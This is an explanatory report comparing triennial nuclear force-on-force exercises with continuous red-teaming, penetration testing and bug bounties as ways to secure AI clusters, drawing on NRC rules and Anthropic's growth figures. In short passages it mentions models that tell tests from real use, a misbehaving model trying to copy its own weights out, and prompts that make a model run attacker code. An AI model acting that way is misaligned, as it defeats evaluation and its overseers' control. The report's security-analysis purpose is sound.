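# Periodic force-on-force exercises versus continuous adversarial testing for fast-changing AI infrastructure

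## What are force-on-force exercises and continuous adversarial testing?

A force-on-force exercise is a staged attack on a real site by a mock adversary team, with the site's own guards defending. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear plants, has held these exercises at power plants since 1991, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), and each plant now has one every three years. Continuous adversarial testing covers methods that repeatedly attack an organisation's systems, week after week: permanent teams of authorised attackers, software that replays or devises attacks, and standing offers of money to outsiders who report flaws. Force-on-force exercises come from physical security, while the continuous methods come from computer security. AI developers have reason to look at both because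 they run large computing sites that hold many things worth stealing.

### What an AI developer has to protect

An AI cluster is a set of linked accelerators (chips for AI calculations), storage, networks and control software that a developer uses to train and run models. A hypothetical developer has one cluster, in a fenced data centre in open country. Its 400 researchers work on the cluster remotely from a city office, and customers use the finished models over the internet.

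The model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, concentrate the most value in a single target, because whoever copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, explains that a thief avoids the enormous computing power, data and know-how needed to train a frontier model. Running a stolen model takes only some computing power and knowledge of its architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. The weights fill terabytes, so copying them out produces traffic that a monitoring system has a chance of catching.

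Defenders get no such help with research secrets. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Stealing the ideas behind such gains could save a rival years. These ideas are in code, documents, chat channels and people's heads, and they can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, that some amount to a couple of lines of code. At the imagined cluster, even the best guards at the data centre would do little to protect secrets kept mainly in the city office.

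The developer also has to prevent tampering with the training data, the code or the model. Thiergart warned of sabotage so gradual that a developer would waste months on an underperforming model without knowing why. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for the most sensitive AI systems, therefore covers a model's inputs and outputs as well as the weights, research and software. An attacker could poison the inputs or use the outputs to reverse-engineer the model.

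These assets do not stay in one place. RAND lists five environments in which models need protection: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service for customers, and installations that other organisations run on their own premises. In May 2025 Thiergart noted that some researchers still had weights on their laptops. The draft standard would confine the most sensitive weights to enclaves, each inside a single building and on a network with no outside connection.

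Attack methods are just as varied. RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from exploiting unpatched software and using stolen passwords to bribery, extortion and armed break-in, and warns that extra protection against one category does not make up for a gap in another. Testing only the network would leave many of these methods untried.

### Which attacker the defences must stop

No site can withstand every attacker, so a test result means little unless the attacker's strength is specified. Nuclear regulators specify it in the design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. The NRC has included such descriptions in its regulations since 1979 and reviews them regularly. The federal rule, eCFR's *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, describes well-trained attackers who are "willing to kill or be killed" and have automatic weapons, explosives and help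 from an insider. They may attack in several groups through several entrances. The rule also covers vehicle bombs on land and water, and cyber attack. The finer details are in documents that the public cannot see, according to NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2005), the notice of an earlier revision.

The description limits what an exercise can show. Lyman (2026), a critic of the NRC at the Union of Concerned Scientists, points out in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* that the agency never required plants to defend against attack by jets or drones. A plant can therefore do well in its exercise and still be vulnerable to both.

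The nearest equivalent for AI developers is RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by their money, skill, staff and existing access, and defined each level by the class it should stop. It also suggested testing for each level, in addition to everything at the levels below.

| Level | Attacker that the system should stop | Testing that RAND adds at this level |
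|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Internal reviews |
| SL2 | OC2: professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | External reviews; bug bounties |
| SL3 | OC3: cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Ongoing penetration tests, including of buildings; red-teaming by an elite outside team, with insider scenarios |
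| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state groups, which the top states can mount more than 100 times a year | Ongoing red-teaming of the interfaces to the weights; trial attempts to smuggle weights out |
| SL5 | OC5: the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority | Active search for flaws that nobody has yet discovered |

Thiergart and colleagues describe the top class as roughly equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for the time being. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were just completing SL2 and moving towards SL3.

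RAND's scale differs from the design basis threat in two ways that matter for testing. First, it is guidance, so a developer, unlike a nuclear plant, can choose which attacker to prepare for. Second, the experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Because of this disagreement, a checklist of controls is weak evidence of security at those levels, and actual attempts to break in are stronger evidence.

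### The kinds of test

At the imagined cluster, a force-on-force exercise would send mock attackers over the fence towards the storage racks while guards tried to stop them. In the first phase of the nuclear version, as NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes it, inspectors walk the site and play out attacks on a mock-up. With help from active-duty special operations troops, they then write scenarios aimed at the weak points they noticed. In the second phase, mock attackers try those scenarios with simulated weapons and explosives. The plant has to field two guard forces, one for the exercise and one to keep protecting the site. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* gives the strain on staffing as one reason the agency suspended the programme after September 2001.

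A penetration test is an authorised search for exploitable weaknesses within a defined scope and period. The developer might give a specialist firm two weeks to look for ways through the login system that researchers use from the city office. The firm would list the flaws it found in that system, but would not test the fence, the guards or the customer service.

A red team is a group of people or software agents authorised to attack an organisation as a real adversary would. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats this imitation of an adversary as the defining feature. The team starts with a goal, such as copying the weights, and may combine a deceptive email, a borrowed badge and a badly configured server to reach it. A standing red team does this all year. A threat-led penetration test is a long red-team operation on live systems. An authority oversees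 the test, and the testers use intelligence about real attackers.

Breach-and-attack simulation software repeatedly runs safe versions of known attack techniques and records whether defences block or detect them. For example, it might try every night to send a large dummy file from the cluster's storage to an outside address and log whether an alarm goes off. Automated attack agents look for new attack routes instead of replaying known ones.

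A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for reporting security flaws within a stated scope. An outsider who noticed that the customer-facing service leaked access keys could report it for payment, but would not have permission to climb the fence or befriend a guard.

### Four differences between the methods

The methods differ in how often they run, how deep they go, what they cover and who learns the result. The table shows the usual pattern, though a developer could vary most of it.

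| Method | How often | How deep | What it covers | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force-on-force exercise | Every three years at US nuclear plants | A whole attack, up to a simulated loss | Buildings, guards, command under pressure | The site and the regulator; the public sees totals |
| Penetration test | One engagement at a time | Individual flaws, with proof that they work | Whatever the contract names, usually networks | The developer, and anyone it chooses to show |
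| Standing red team | All year, in campaigns | A chain of steps towards a goal | Networks and people; buildings if the rules allow | The developer's security staff and managers |
| Breach-and-attack simulation | Daily or more often | Single known techniques | Networks and monitoring systems | The developer's security staff |
| Bug bounty | Always open | Usually one flaw per report | Systems that outsiders can reach | The finder and the developer; sometimes the public later |

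There is a trade-off between how often a test can run and how deep it goes. Software can repeat a known technique every night at almost no cost, while a staged assault occupies a second guard force and a team of inspectors for days. The methods also cover different problems, so doing more of one does not replace the other. The NRC inspects cybersecurity under a separate procedure from its force-on-force exercises. In 2025, its 26 cybersecurity inspections at power plants produced 41 findings, and its 18 force-on-force inspections produced five. Almost all the findings were of very low significance, so the counts are a poor measure of danger, but they show that inspectors looking at networks find problems that a mock assault is not designed to find.

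### Testing to improve and testing to assure

A developer looking for flaws to fix can use almost any competent attack, because a flaw is worth fixing however the testers found it. A regulator watching the same test wants to know whether protection is adequate, and has to judge this largely from attacks that failed. A failed attack is good evidence only if the attackers were as strong as the threat, chose their own scenarios and had no reason to lose.

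The nuclear exercises have always served both purposes, with some tension between them. An older NRC leaflet, *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, said that these "are not pass/fail inspections" and called them a means to evaluate and improve security. Yet the NRC also grades each exercise as effective, marginal, ineffective or indeterminate, and reports the totals to Congress. For 2025 it rated 30 of 33 effective. It does not publish the details of serious weaknesses because attackers could use them.

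The balance is now shifting towards improvement. In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided that exercise outcomes should be about learning and correcting weaknesses, and that after the current three-year cycle the agency should observe an exercise that the plant itself conducts (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Lyman objects that this gives up the independence the exercises had when the agency supplied the attackers and picked the scenarios, and that it gives plant owners many chances to favour their guards. Lyman has campaigned on this for over two decades, but the point about incentives is sound. It applies mainly to assurance, because a plant-run exercise can still expose weaknesses, and managers who no longer fear a bad grade may look harder for them.

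AI developers, by contrast, do plenty of testing for their own use but little that outsiders can rely on. Brundage (2026), in a paper on auditing frontier AI developers, argues that outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether the companies' safety and security claims are accurate. Part of the difficulty is that a security team cannot responsibly publish everything it knows about its defences. If the imagined developer announced that its software had blocked ten thousand simulated attacks last month, a regulator would still have to find out what those attacks were and whether any resembled what a capable thief would try.

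### Two activities called red teaming

The phrase "red teaming" has a second meaning in AI. Cyber red teams attack infrastructure, including networks, accounts, buildings and staff. AI red teams mostly probe a model's behaviour, for example by trying to get it to give instructions for a weapon. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 69 papers on cyber red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming. None of the cyber papers described an attack on an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported a scanning or vulnerability analysis stage, which is routine in cyber work.

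The two activities also have different difficulties. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in an international review of AI safety, report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities before release. A storage server cannot make that distinction, but guards and engineers can if they know an exercise is on. Lyman recalls that in the 1990s plant owners strengthened their security before the NRC's visits.

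Testing a model and testing its infrastructure overlap. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes prompts that cause a model to run an attacker's code, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a new type of insider that might try to copy itself out. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the teams that do each kind of testing should merge, because real attackers take the weakest route. For cluster security, it is useful to separate the tests by target. Getting a customer-facing service to produce forbidden text tests the model, while using that service to reach the storage network tests the infrastructure.

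### How long does a result hold?

Suppose the imagined cluster does well in a January exercise with strong attackers, independent scenarios and honest scoring. By the following January, the developer may have opened a second building, replaced the network, hired 200 people and trained a model worth far more to thieves, who may also have better tools. The first January's result was correct, but the site has since changed in most of the ways that matter to an attacker.

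A nuclear regulator accepts that risk for three years at a time. Whether a regulator of AI developers could do the same depends on the test interval (the time between two tests of the same thing) and on how much the site, the attackers and the assets they target change during it. Continuous methods shorten the interval to days, but most don't test the guards or the building. For either approach, the question is whether a sound test result remains informative until the next test.

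## Why are nuclear plants tested every three years, and what does that interval assume?

The three-year interval comes more from politics and staffing than from any estimate of how long a test result stays valid. It works at a nuclear plant because smaller tests and inspections fill the time between exercises, and federal rules require the plant to check how a change would affect its security.

### From eight years to three

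The NRC started its exercises in 1991, though no law required them. All plant owners agreed to take part, and the exercises had no set frequency, according to GAO's *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened* (2003), a review by the audit office of the US Congress. In practice, the NRC tested each site about once every eight years.

By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and at 27 of the 57 the mock attackers managed to simulate a meltdown, according to Lyman. Lyman says the industry pushed the agency into closing the programme that summer, and that the agency restored it only after dissenting staff went to the press. Plant owners then offered to run the exercises themselves while the NRC watched. The agency was about to accept when the attacks of September 2001 made weakening plant security politically unpopular.

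By September 2003, NRC officials were planning an exercise at each plant every three years, and GAO expected them to need more inspectors to keep that pace. The redesigned programme began in November 2004. Congress made the three-year interval law in 2005 by adding Section 170D to the Atomic Energy Act. The section, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Security evaluations*, requires the NRC to evaluate each plant's guards "not less often than once every 3 years". The evaluations must include force-on-force exercises that simulate the design basis threat as far as practicable, and the NRC must mitigate conflicts of interest that could influence the results. Because the law sets only a minimum frequency, the NRC could test more often.

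Department of Energy rules called for an exercise once a year at every site that handles nuclear weapons material. Department officials told GAO that they wanted up-to-date information on each site, and that sites keep up their standards when the next exercise is only a few months away. Both reasons also apply to power plants, so the three-year interval looks like a compromise to limit cost.

A three-year cycle also means that the regulator takes three years to test every plant. In 2004 the NRC was relying largely on exercises to test the plants' new security plans, and GAO pointed out that some sites would not have their exercise until the end of the cycle. Another revision of the design basis threat would push that date back further.

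The interval has not changed since 2005, but each inspection now includes fewer mock attacks. Inspections originally included three. The NRC cut this to two in 2014 and to one in January 2026.

### One inspection, step by step

The NRC's inspectors prepare in the office and then spend two separate weeks on site. The first, which the NRC calls planning week, is for walking the site and running attacks on a mock-up. At the end of that week, the inspectors give their scenarios to the mock adversary force, which plans a detailed mission for the inspectors to approve.

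A gap of two weeks follows, increasing to three weeks from 2027. The attackers use this time to rehearse, while the plant writes the schedules that the exercise controllers will follow and works out how to simulate anything too dangerous to do for real. The plant can also challenge parts of a scenario it considers unrealistic, too vague or beyond the design basis threat.

Inspectors watch the mock attack during exercise week and the plant's own critique afterwards. They also check that the plant has entered each deficiency in its system for correcting problems. The plant knows the dates well ahead, partly so that it can staff the second guard force.

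NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the staff paper behind this year's changes, gives a nominal figure of 393 inspector hours for one force-on-force inspection, or about ten working weeks for one person. Spread over three years, that is 131 hours a year, nearly half of the 287 hours a year that the agency allowed for all its routine security inspections at a plant. Nuclear News mistook the 287 hours for the time spent on the exercises alone. Holding the same force-on-force inspection every year would raise the annual total for all routine security inspections to 549 hours.

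A legal deadline does not guarantee that exercises happen on schedule. The NRC cancelled three exercises in 2025, two because of bad weather and one because Congress had not passed a budget. At the River Bend plant, the budget lapse and an unplanned shutdown delayed the inspection until early 2026.

### What happens between the inspections

Every nuclear plant also holds its own exercises in the years between the triennial tests, as NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* explains. The current rules, as described in the NRC's (2026) June proposal to relax them, require each plant to run at least one full force-on-force exercise a year, and every guard on every shift must take part in one annually. Each plant must also hold four tactical response drills a year to practise parts of the defence, and review its whole security programme every 24 months.

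Inspectors also visit plants between exercises. Until this year, the NRC had 11 security inspection procedures for power plants. Two were due every year, three every two years and six every three years. In 2025, inspectors completed 53 checks of how plants control access, 53 of changes to security plans, 27 of guard training and 15 of security equipment. Plants also report each quarter how much of the time their intrusion detectors were working.

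The NRC also keeps at least two resident inspectors at each site, according to *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Access Control*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. They can notice a broken gate on the day it breaks. But GAO noted in 2003 that they concentrate on safety and are not security specialists, so they are a weaker substitute for an exercise than one might expect from their constant presence.

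Only the full mock attack run by the NRC is on a three-year cycle. The quarterly figures or an equipment inspection should reveal a camera that fails in the second year, but a flaw in the overall defence strategy might go unnoticed unless the plant's own annual exercise happens to expose it.

### How change control keeps an old result useful

A plant's guards might defeat the mock attackers one year, and the plant might build a storage shed near its fence the next. If the shed hides intruders from a camera, the exercise result no longer describes the site. Change control means checking the effect of such a change before making it.

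Section 73.55 of the federal regulations requires written security plans that, in the words of the eCFR, "identify, describe, and account for site-specific conditions". These plans give the plant and the NRC a record of the defences that the exercise tested. Under Section 50.54(p), a plant may change its plan without prior NRC approval only if it judges that the change will not make the plan less effective. Section 73.58 covers changes in which safety and security affect each other. For example, scaffolding for a safety repair could block a guard's line of fire, and a new security barrier could delay a worker who has to reach a valve.

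These rules make it possible to draw conclusions about a plant's current defences from an old test. If the defences stopped the attackers in March, and no change since then has made them less effective, they should still stop the same attackers today. This reasoning depends on correctly judging whether each change weakened the defences, and the plant makes most of those judgements itself. Changes that are harmless individually can also combine to open a route for attackers. Inspectors found nothing wrong in their 53 checks of plan changes in 2025, which is mildly reassuring, but the checks are short, nominally seven hours each.

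In the 1990s, a gap in change control meant that a plant's good exercise result could stop being valid as soon as the inspectors left. GAO examined reports on 80 exercises and found that in at least 45 the plant had added guards, barriers, defensive positions or training beforehand. Ten of those 45 plants failed to defeat the attackers at least once, compared with 19 of the 35 that relied on their normal defences. A plant could legally drop the additions after the exercise because they had never been part of its security plan, and the NRC could enforce only the plan. The Department of Energy avoided this problem by making its sites write any improvements into their plans and sending inspectors back to check that they were still in place. The NRC instead stopped plants from adding guards or barriers for the exercise from November 2000.

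### Results since 2004

The Congressional Research Service (2010) counted 112 inspections from the start of the new programme through 2009, typically with three mock attacks each. In eight of those attacks, or roughly one in 40, the attackers simulated destroying a complete target set. A target set is the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel.

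Failures have remained rare. The NRC has recorded between zero and two ineffective exercises a year since 2018, and eight in total. In 2025, it rated all but three exercises effective. Two were ineffective and one was marginal, meaning that the attackers reached part of a target set but not all of it.

This is a far better record than the 27 failures at 57 plants in the 1990s. The shorter interval may have helped, but the NRC also toughened the threat, retrained the attackers and ordered stronger defences, so the interval's effect cannot be separated from theirs. One would expect a steady, low failure rate at sites that change slowly. Yet the NRC reports that inspectors still find deficiencies at plants that have been through several rounds, including weaknesses that could not be found by reading the security plan. A failed exercise also doesn't show when the weakness arose, which could have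 been the week before or soon after the previous inspection, almost three years earlier.

Cybersecurity inspections, by contrast, have produced more findings than any other kind since they became routine in 2022. In 2025, 41 of the 61 security findings at power plants were about cybersecurity. The NRC expects the number of cybersecurity findings to fall as the plants' programmes mature.

### The changes of 2026

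In April 2026, the Commission decided to hand force-on-force exercises over to the plants after the 2026–2028 cycle and to inspect cybersecurity every three years instead of every two.

In their February paper, the NRC's staff asked for two NRC exercises in a single visit, because one attack may end quickly, test only a narrow route and involve few of the guards. To make room, the NRC would have given up its separate observation of a plant-run exercise. The Commission instead kept the observation, allowed only one NRC exercise per inspection and added the later handover. Lyman says the staff never offered the handover as an option. The handover resembles the Nuclear Energy Institute's July 2025 request that the agency eliminate NRC-led exercises and adopt exercises led by the plants.

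The staff's general argument was that inspectors spent too much time checking separate requirements and too little watching how well a plant performed. Fewer, broader inspections would also cut travel and disruption. Plant operators would help write the attack scenarios, as they already do for emergency-preparedness exercises. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, told Nuclear News that operators know their own buildings best, so their help would make scenarios more realistic, and that the agency would still choose the target. Ending formal ratings would discourage a "win or lose" attitude. NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) puts the overall saving at about half the resources previously needed.

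The staff were also open about the drawbacks. The NRC paper warns that:

- inspectors may miss violations in lower-risk areas, and some areas may go without regular inspection;
- the agency may learn of cybersecurity deficiencies later, just as plants install more digital equipment;
- the quality of scenarios may vary from plant to plant;
- outsiders may see the oversight as less direct and the plants as less accountable.

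The cybersecurity decision is harder to defend because it lengthens the interval in the area with the most findings. The staff argued that many findings were to be expected while the requirement was new, and that compliance has since improved. Security findings of all kinds fell by 48 percent between 2024 and 2025, with cybersecurity among the main contributors to the fall. But some of that fall may be due to reduced inspection, since the NRC did fewer security inspections in 2025 and from June told inspectors to check only the minimum number of samples.

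The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) criticises the handover of the exercises. In it, Lyman argues that the loss of independence is a legal problem because the conflicts of interest would violate the mandate from Congress. The law is less clear than that. Section 170D tells the Commission to conduct evaluations that include exercises, which could be read as allowing it to evaluate an exercise that someone else runs. The separate duty to mitigate conflicts of interest is a bigger obstacle. The NRC now meets it with independent attackers, standardised equipment and its own scenarios, none of which it uses when it observes a plant's exercise. The staff have until June 2028 to explain how the transition will work, and the objection will stand unless their plan replaces these safeguards.

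The rule proposed in June would also reduce the plants' own testing. The NRC argues that guard training is mature and that full exercises use more resources than any other part of that training. As of September, the agency expected to publish the final rule on 12 January 2027, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

| Check | Before | After | Status |
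|---|---|---|---|
| Force-on-force exercise under NRC inspection | NRC runs it every three years | From 2029, the plant runs it and the NRC observes | Decided in April 2026 |
| NRC cybersecurity inspection | Every two years | Every three years | Decided in April 2026 |
| NRC check of changes to security plans | Every year | One of eight areas from which inspectors choose samples each year | Decided in April 2026 |
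| Plant's own full exercise | At least once a year | At least once a year | No change proposed |
| Each guard's part in a full exercise | Once a year | Once every three years | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Tactical response drills | Four a year | Two a year | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Plant's review of its security programme | Every 24 months | Timing based on risk | Proposed in June 2026 |

Each of these reductions might be reasonable alone, but the argument for each one relies on the other checks. The NRC can step back from the exercises if plants test themselves well, and a guard can skip two annual exercises out of three if drills and reviews catch any decline. Making all the reductions together weakens both arguments. The change to plan inspections matters particularly because in some years nobody from the NRC may check whether a plant's changes have undermined its last result.

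### What the interval assumes

An exercise result can stay useful for three years if a plant's layout and targets stay fixed, the official threat rarely changes, the guard force is stable, and the owner controls any other change. AI clusters do not meet all of these conditions.

A fixed layout lets inspectors build on earlier work. They use reports from previous inspections to plan the next mock attack, which would make little sense if the owner had rebuilt the site in between. The Department of Energy also keeps a catalogue of approved attack scenarios for each site and uses them until they no longer apply. When a plant's condition changes drastically, the NRC does not rely only on the three-year schedule. It has issued special inspection procedures for closed plants preparing to reopen, so that inspectors can judge their security before they restart.

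The targets are equally stable. Attackers have to damage the core or the spent fuel to cause a large release of radiation, and neither becomes much more attractive from one year to the next. Until this year, the NRC reviewed a plant's target sets only once every three years and allotted a nominal nine hours to each review. Its 22 reviews in 2025 produced no findings.

The official description of the threat has changed only occasionally. The NRC revised it in 1993, after the first bombing of the World Trade Center and a vehicle intrusion at the Three Mile Island plant, and again in 2003 and 2007. Plants had 18 months to comply with the 2003 version. Such a revision makes every earlier result less informative, because the old exercises tested the defences against a weaker attacker. Between revisions, real attackers may improve while the mock ones stay within the existing description, and the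 exercise results would not show this.

An exercise also tests only the guards who take part. Its result applies to the rest of the guard force only if they have similar training, and it remains valid only if enough guards stay. Annual participation by every guard supports this assumption. Under the proposed rule, a new guard could work for almost three years before taking part in a full exercise. The rest of the workforce is less stable, since plants bring in hundreds of temporary workers for maintenance, mostly during refuelling. Since 2003, the NRC has required background checks before these workers can move around a plant unescorted.

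Through change control, the owner learns when the layout, targets or guard force no longer match what the exercise tested. It cannot detect changes in the attackers, so the regulator has to rely on intelligence for those. When change control works, the date of the last exercise matters less. A plant has reason to test at once if it has moved its guard posts, but little reason to test early if nothing important has changed. Without change control, neither the owner nor the regulator can tell whether a two-year-old result still describes the site.

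## How fast do AI clusters, their staff and their value change?

The parts of an AI cluster change at different speeds. A developer may keep a building for 20 years and the equipment inside it for five, while releasing a new model every couple of months and changing its code every hour. The claim that AI infrastructure changes within months is therefore fair for the systems a network attacker would encounter, but much weaker for the fence, the guards and the building.

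Most of the figures below concern Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which disclosed much about itself when it filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026. Anthropic is growing unusually fast, so a smaller or older company may change more slowly.

### What a cluster consists of

Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divide the computing environment of an AI data centre into four zones:

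- the computing zone, with the accelerators and the fast networks that link them;
- the storage zone, which holds training data and models;
- the access zone, where users log in, customers' requests arrive and data moves in and out;
- the management zone, from which administrators configure machines, networks and accounts, and security staff watch for anything unusual.

The draft leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and staff to a separate project. A force-on-force exercise would mainly test the perimeter, the building and the guards, while most continuous methods involve attacks on the four zones.

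Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits rely on "point-in-time snapshots", which work poorly for AI because models and data keep changing. They recommend automatic, real-time logging instead. They are writing about proving compliance with data rules, but a penetration test also captures a system at one point in time.

### Buildings and power

A developer can add a site in months. Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced in October 2024 that it and the AI developer xAI had built the first Colossus cluster, in Memphis, in 122 days, and that xAI was already doubling it to 200,000 accelerators. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX, which has since taken over xAI, rents capacity at two Colossus clusters to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The contract lasts until May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic might leave long before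 an exercise that a regulator had scheduled for the third year.

Other commitments are much longer. Cape Fear Advisors also describes a 20-year lease on a Kentucky campus with about 401 megawatts of power, which its owner, TeraWulf, will deliver in stages during 2027 and 2028. An exercise held after the first stage would cover only part of the final site, and construction crews would still be coming and going. Once the last building opens, the layout could be nearly as stable as a nuclear plant's.

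Opening dates for AI clusters are hard to predict. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic has sought more computing capacity than cloud providers would supply, and that its contracts do not guarantee delivery when it wants the capacity. Renting a data centre also complicates change control, because the landlord may change the guard force without the developer knowing, whereas a nuclear plant's owner is responsible for its fence, guards and equipment.

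### Accelerators and network design

One of Anthropic's equipment leases will cost about $125.2 billion over five years, according to Franzen. If the term roughly matches the equipment's useful life, the Kentucky building will outlast several generations of machines. New generations arrive more often than every five years. Amazon, for example, released its Trainium2 accelerator in December 2024 and Trainium3 a year later. A developer will often run old and new machines side by side, so the cluster becomes more varied over time.

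Anthropic also uses several makers' chips. InterCapital, an investment firm, lists commitments for both Trainium generations, for the two Colossus clusters and, from 2027, for Google's accelerators. Different accelerators need different drivers and software libraries, and often different networks. If testers show that one job on a Trainium machine cannot read another job's memory, that result is weak evidence about a Google machine, where different software keeps the jobs apart.

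The hardware changes even without an upgrade. Guo and Tomlinson note that in such dense installations parts fail daily, sometimes hourly. Someone has to go to the racks to install each replacement, which may have different firmware (the low-level software stored in the hardware) from the part the testers examined.

### Cluster software, access rules and code

Software divides the hardware among jobs on demand, so a machine that holds model weights this afternoon may run something else tomorrow. Small changes can also have wide effects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some background text and access to the cluster, and within about two hours it had traced the fault to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to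 three days.

This was a reliability fault, but an upgrade could just as easily open a security hole across the whole cluster. A penetration test that ended the day before the upgrade would have covered neither the upgrade nor the fix. The incident also involved an AI model working on a live cluster with real access rights.

The code is changing faster still. According to Anthropic's October filing, amended in early November, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the code contributed at the company in September 2026, up from the 80 percent that The Next Web reported in June. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) adds that average daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. At that rate, an engineer contributes as much code in about 24 days as in three years at the 2024 rate.

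Code volume is a crude measure of security risk. AI may write more lines than a person would for the same task, and much of the code may be for experiments that never touch the login system or the weights. But even if the share that matters for security has fallen to a tenth of what it was in 2024, an engineer would still make three years' worth of relevant changes, at the 2024 pace, in about eight months. The growth rate itself is less certain. In June, *Anthropic Technical Expert* (Richmond, 2026) reported an eightfold increase in code per quarter. The two figures probably use different measures, so they are not good evidence of a jump from eight to 45 within a few months.

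Anthropic has a form of change control. The Next Web reports that an automated Claude reviewer checks every proposed change before it enters the code base. This is more systematic than the NRC's short annual checks of plan changes. But like a plant judging its own changes, Claude is reviewing code that it mostly wrote, so it may overlook the same flaws in review that it overlooked in writing. Reviewing changes one at a time may also miss harmful combinations, as at a nuclear plant.

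A regulator also cannot count on the developer to notice when the pace picks up. Europa Press reports that Anthropic has warned that its data on the speed of development arrive late, so the company might recognise a sharp acceleration only afterwards.

### Staff and contractors

Anthropic had 1,097 employees in early 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic — Headcount*, and about 5,000 by June 2026, according to ontargetish's *Anthropic hits $965B valuation in 5 years, $9.4M revenue per employee*. Both sources are secondary, and the second number is rounded. On these figures, headcount doubled every seven or eight months, and at least 78 percent of the people there in June 2026 had joined since the earlier count. The share would be higher if any of the earlier staff had left and been replaced.

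OpenAI has grown in similar bursts. Pasricha found in *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* that it grew from 375 to 770 employees within 2023, while Anthropic grew from 85 to 300. OpenAI now plans to roughly double its staff again, according to ontargetish.

This growth undermines tests of how people behave. If 5 percent of employees gave away their passwords in a phishing test in early 2025, that result covers fewer than a quarter of the people who now receive such emails. Headcounts also leave out contractors, who may include guards, repair technicians and construction crews.

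AI agents increasingly do work that staff used to do. KSL.com reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) that by September, Claude was leading a quarter of the work of building Anthropic's next models. Unlike human staff, who don't all change at once, agents may all start behaving differently on the day the developer switches them to a new model, while keeping the same access rights.

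### Models and attackers

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February. By late October 2026 it had also released Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 among the company's recent models. Anthropic therefore released five new Opus models in the 11 months after Opus 4.5, or about one every two months.

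The weights need protection well before a release. Developers save copies, called checkpoints, throughout training, and each late checkpoint is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. If the new model uses the same storage and permissions, earlier tests of both still apply. But the decision about which attacker to prepare for may no longer hold, because a more capable model can attract a stronger attacker.

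Attackers' tools also change quickly. AI models' ability to break into networks unaided has improved within months, so a mock attack that failed a year ago may have used methods that a criminal group would now consider basic.

The lifetimes in this table are rough estimates from the figures above.

| Layer | How long a typical configuration lasts | Earlier results that a change would void | Results likely to survive |
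|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings and power | Up to 20 years once complete; months while the site is growing | Exercises that relied on the old entrances, sight lines or guard posts | Exercises at buildings that have not changed |
| Accelerators and network design | About five years for one installation; a new generation each year | Tests of firmware, of separation between jobs and of routes out of the network | Tests of identical machines with the same firmware |
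| Cluster software and access rules | Days to weeks | Penetration tests of the changed service; routes that depended on old permissions | Tests of services isolated from the change |
| Code | Hours to days | Searches for flaws in the changed code and in whatever relies on it | Tests of code that nobody has touched |
| Staff and contractors | Seven or eight months for Anthropic's headcount to double | Fake-email tests and insider scenarios | Tests of the vetting process, if it still copes with the numbers |
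| Models held | About two months between releases | The choice of attacker that the defences must stop | Tests of storage that the new model also uses |
| Attackers | Months, unseen by the owner | Failed attacks with older tools | Successful attacks, until the developer fixes the flaw |

### How the value of the assets grows and decays

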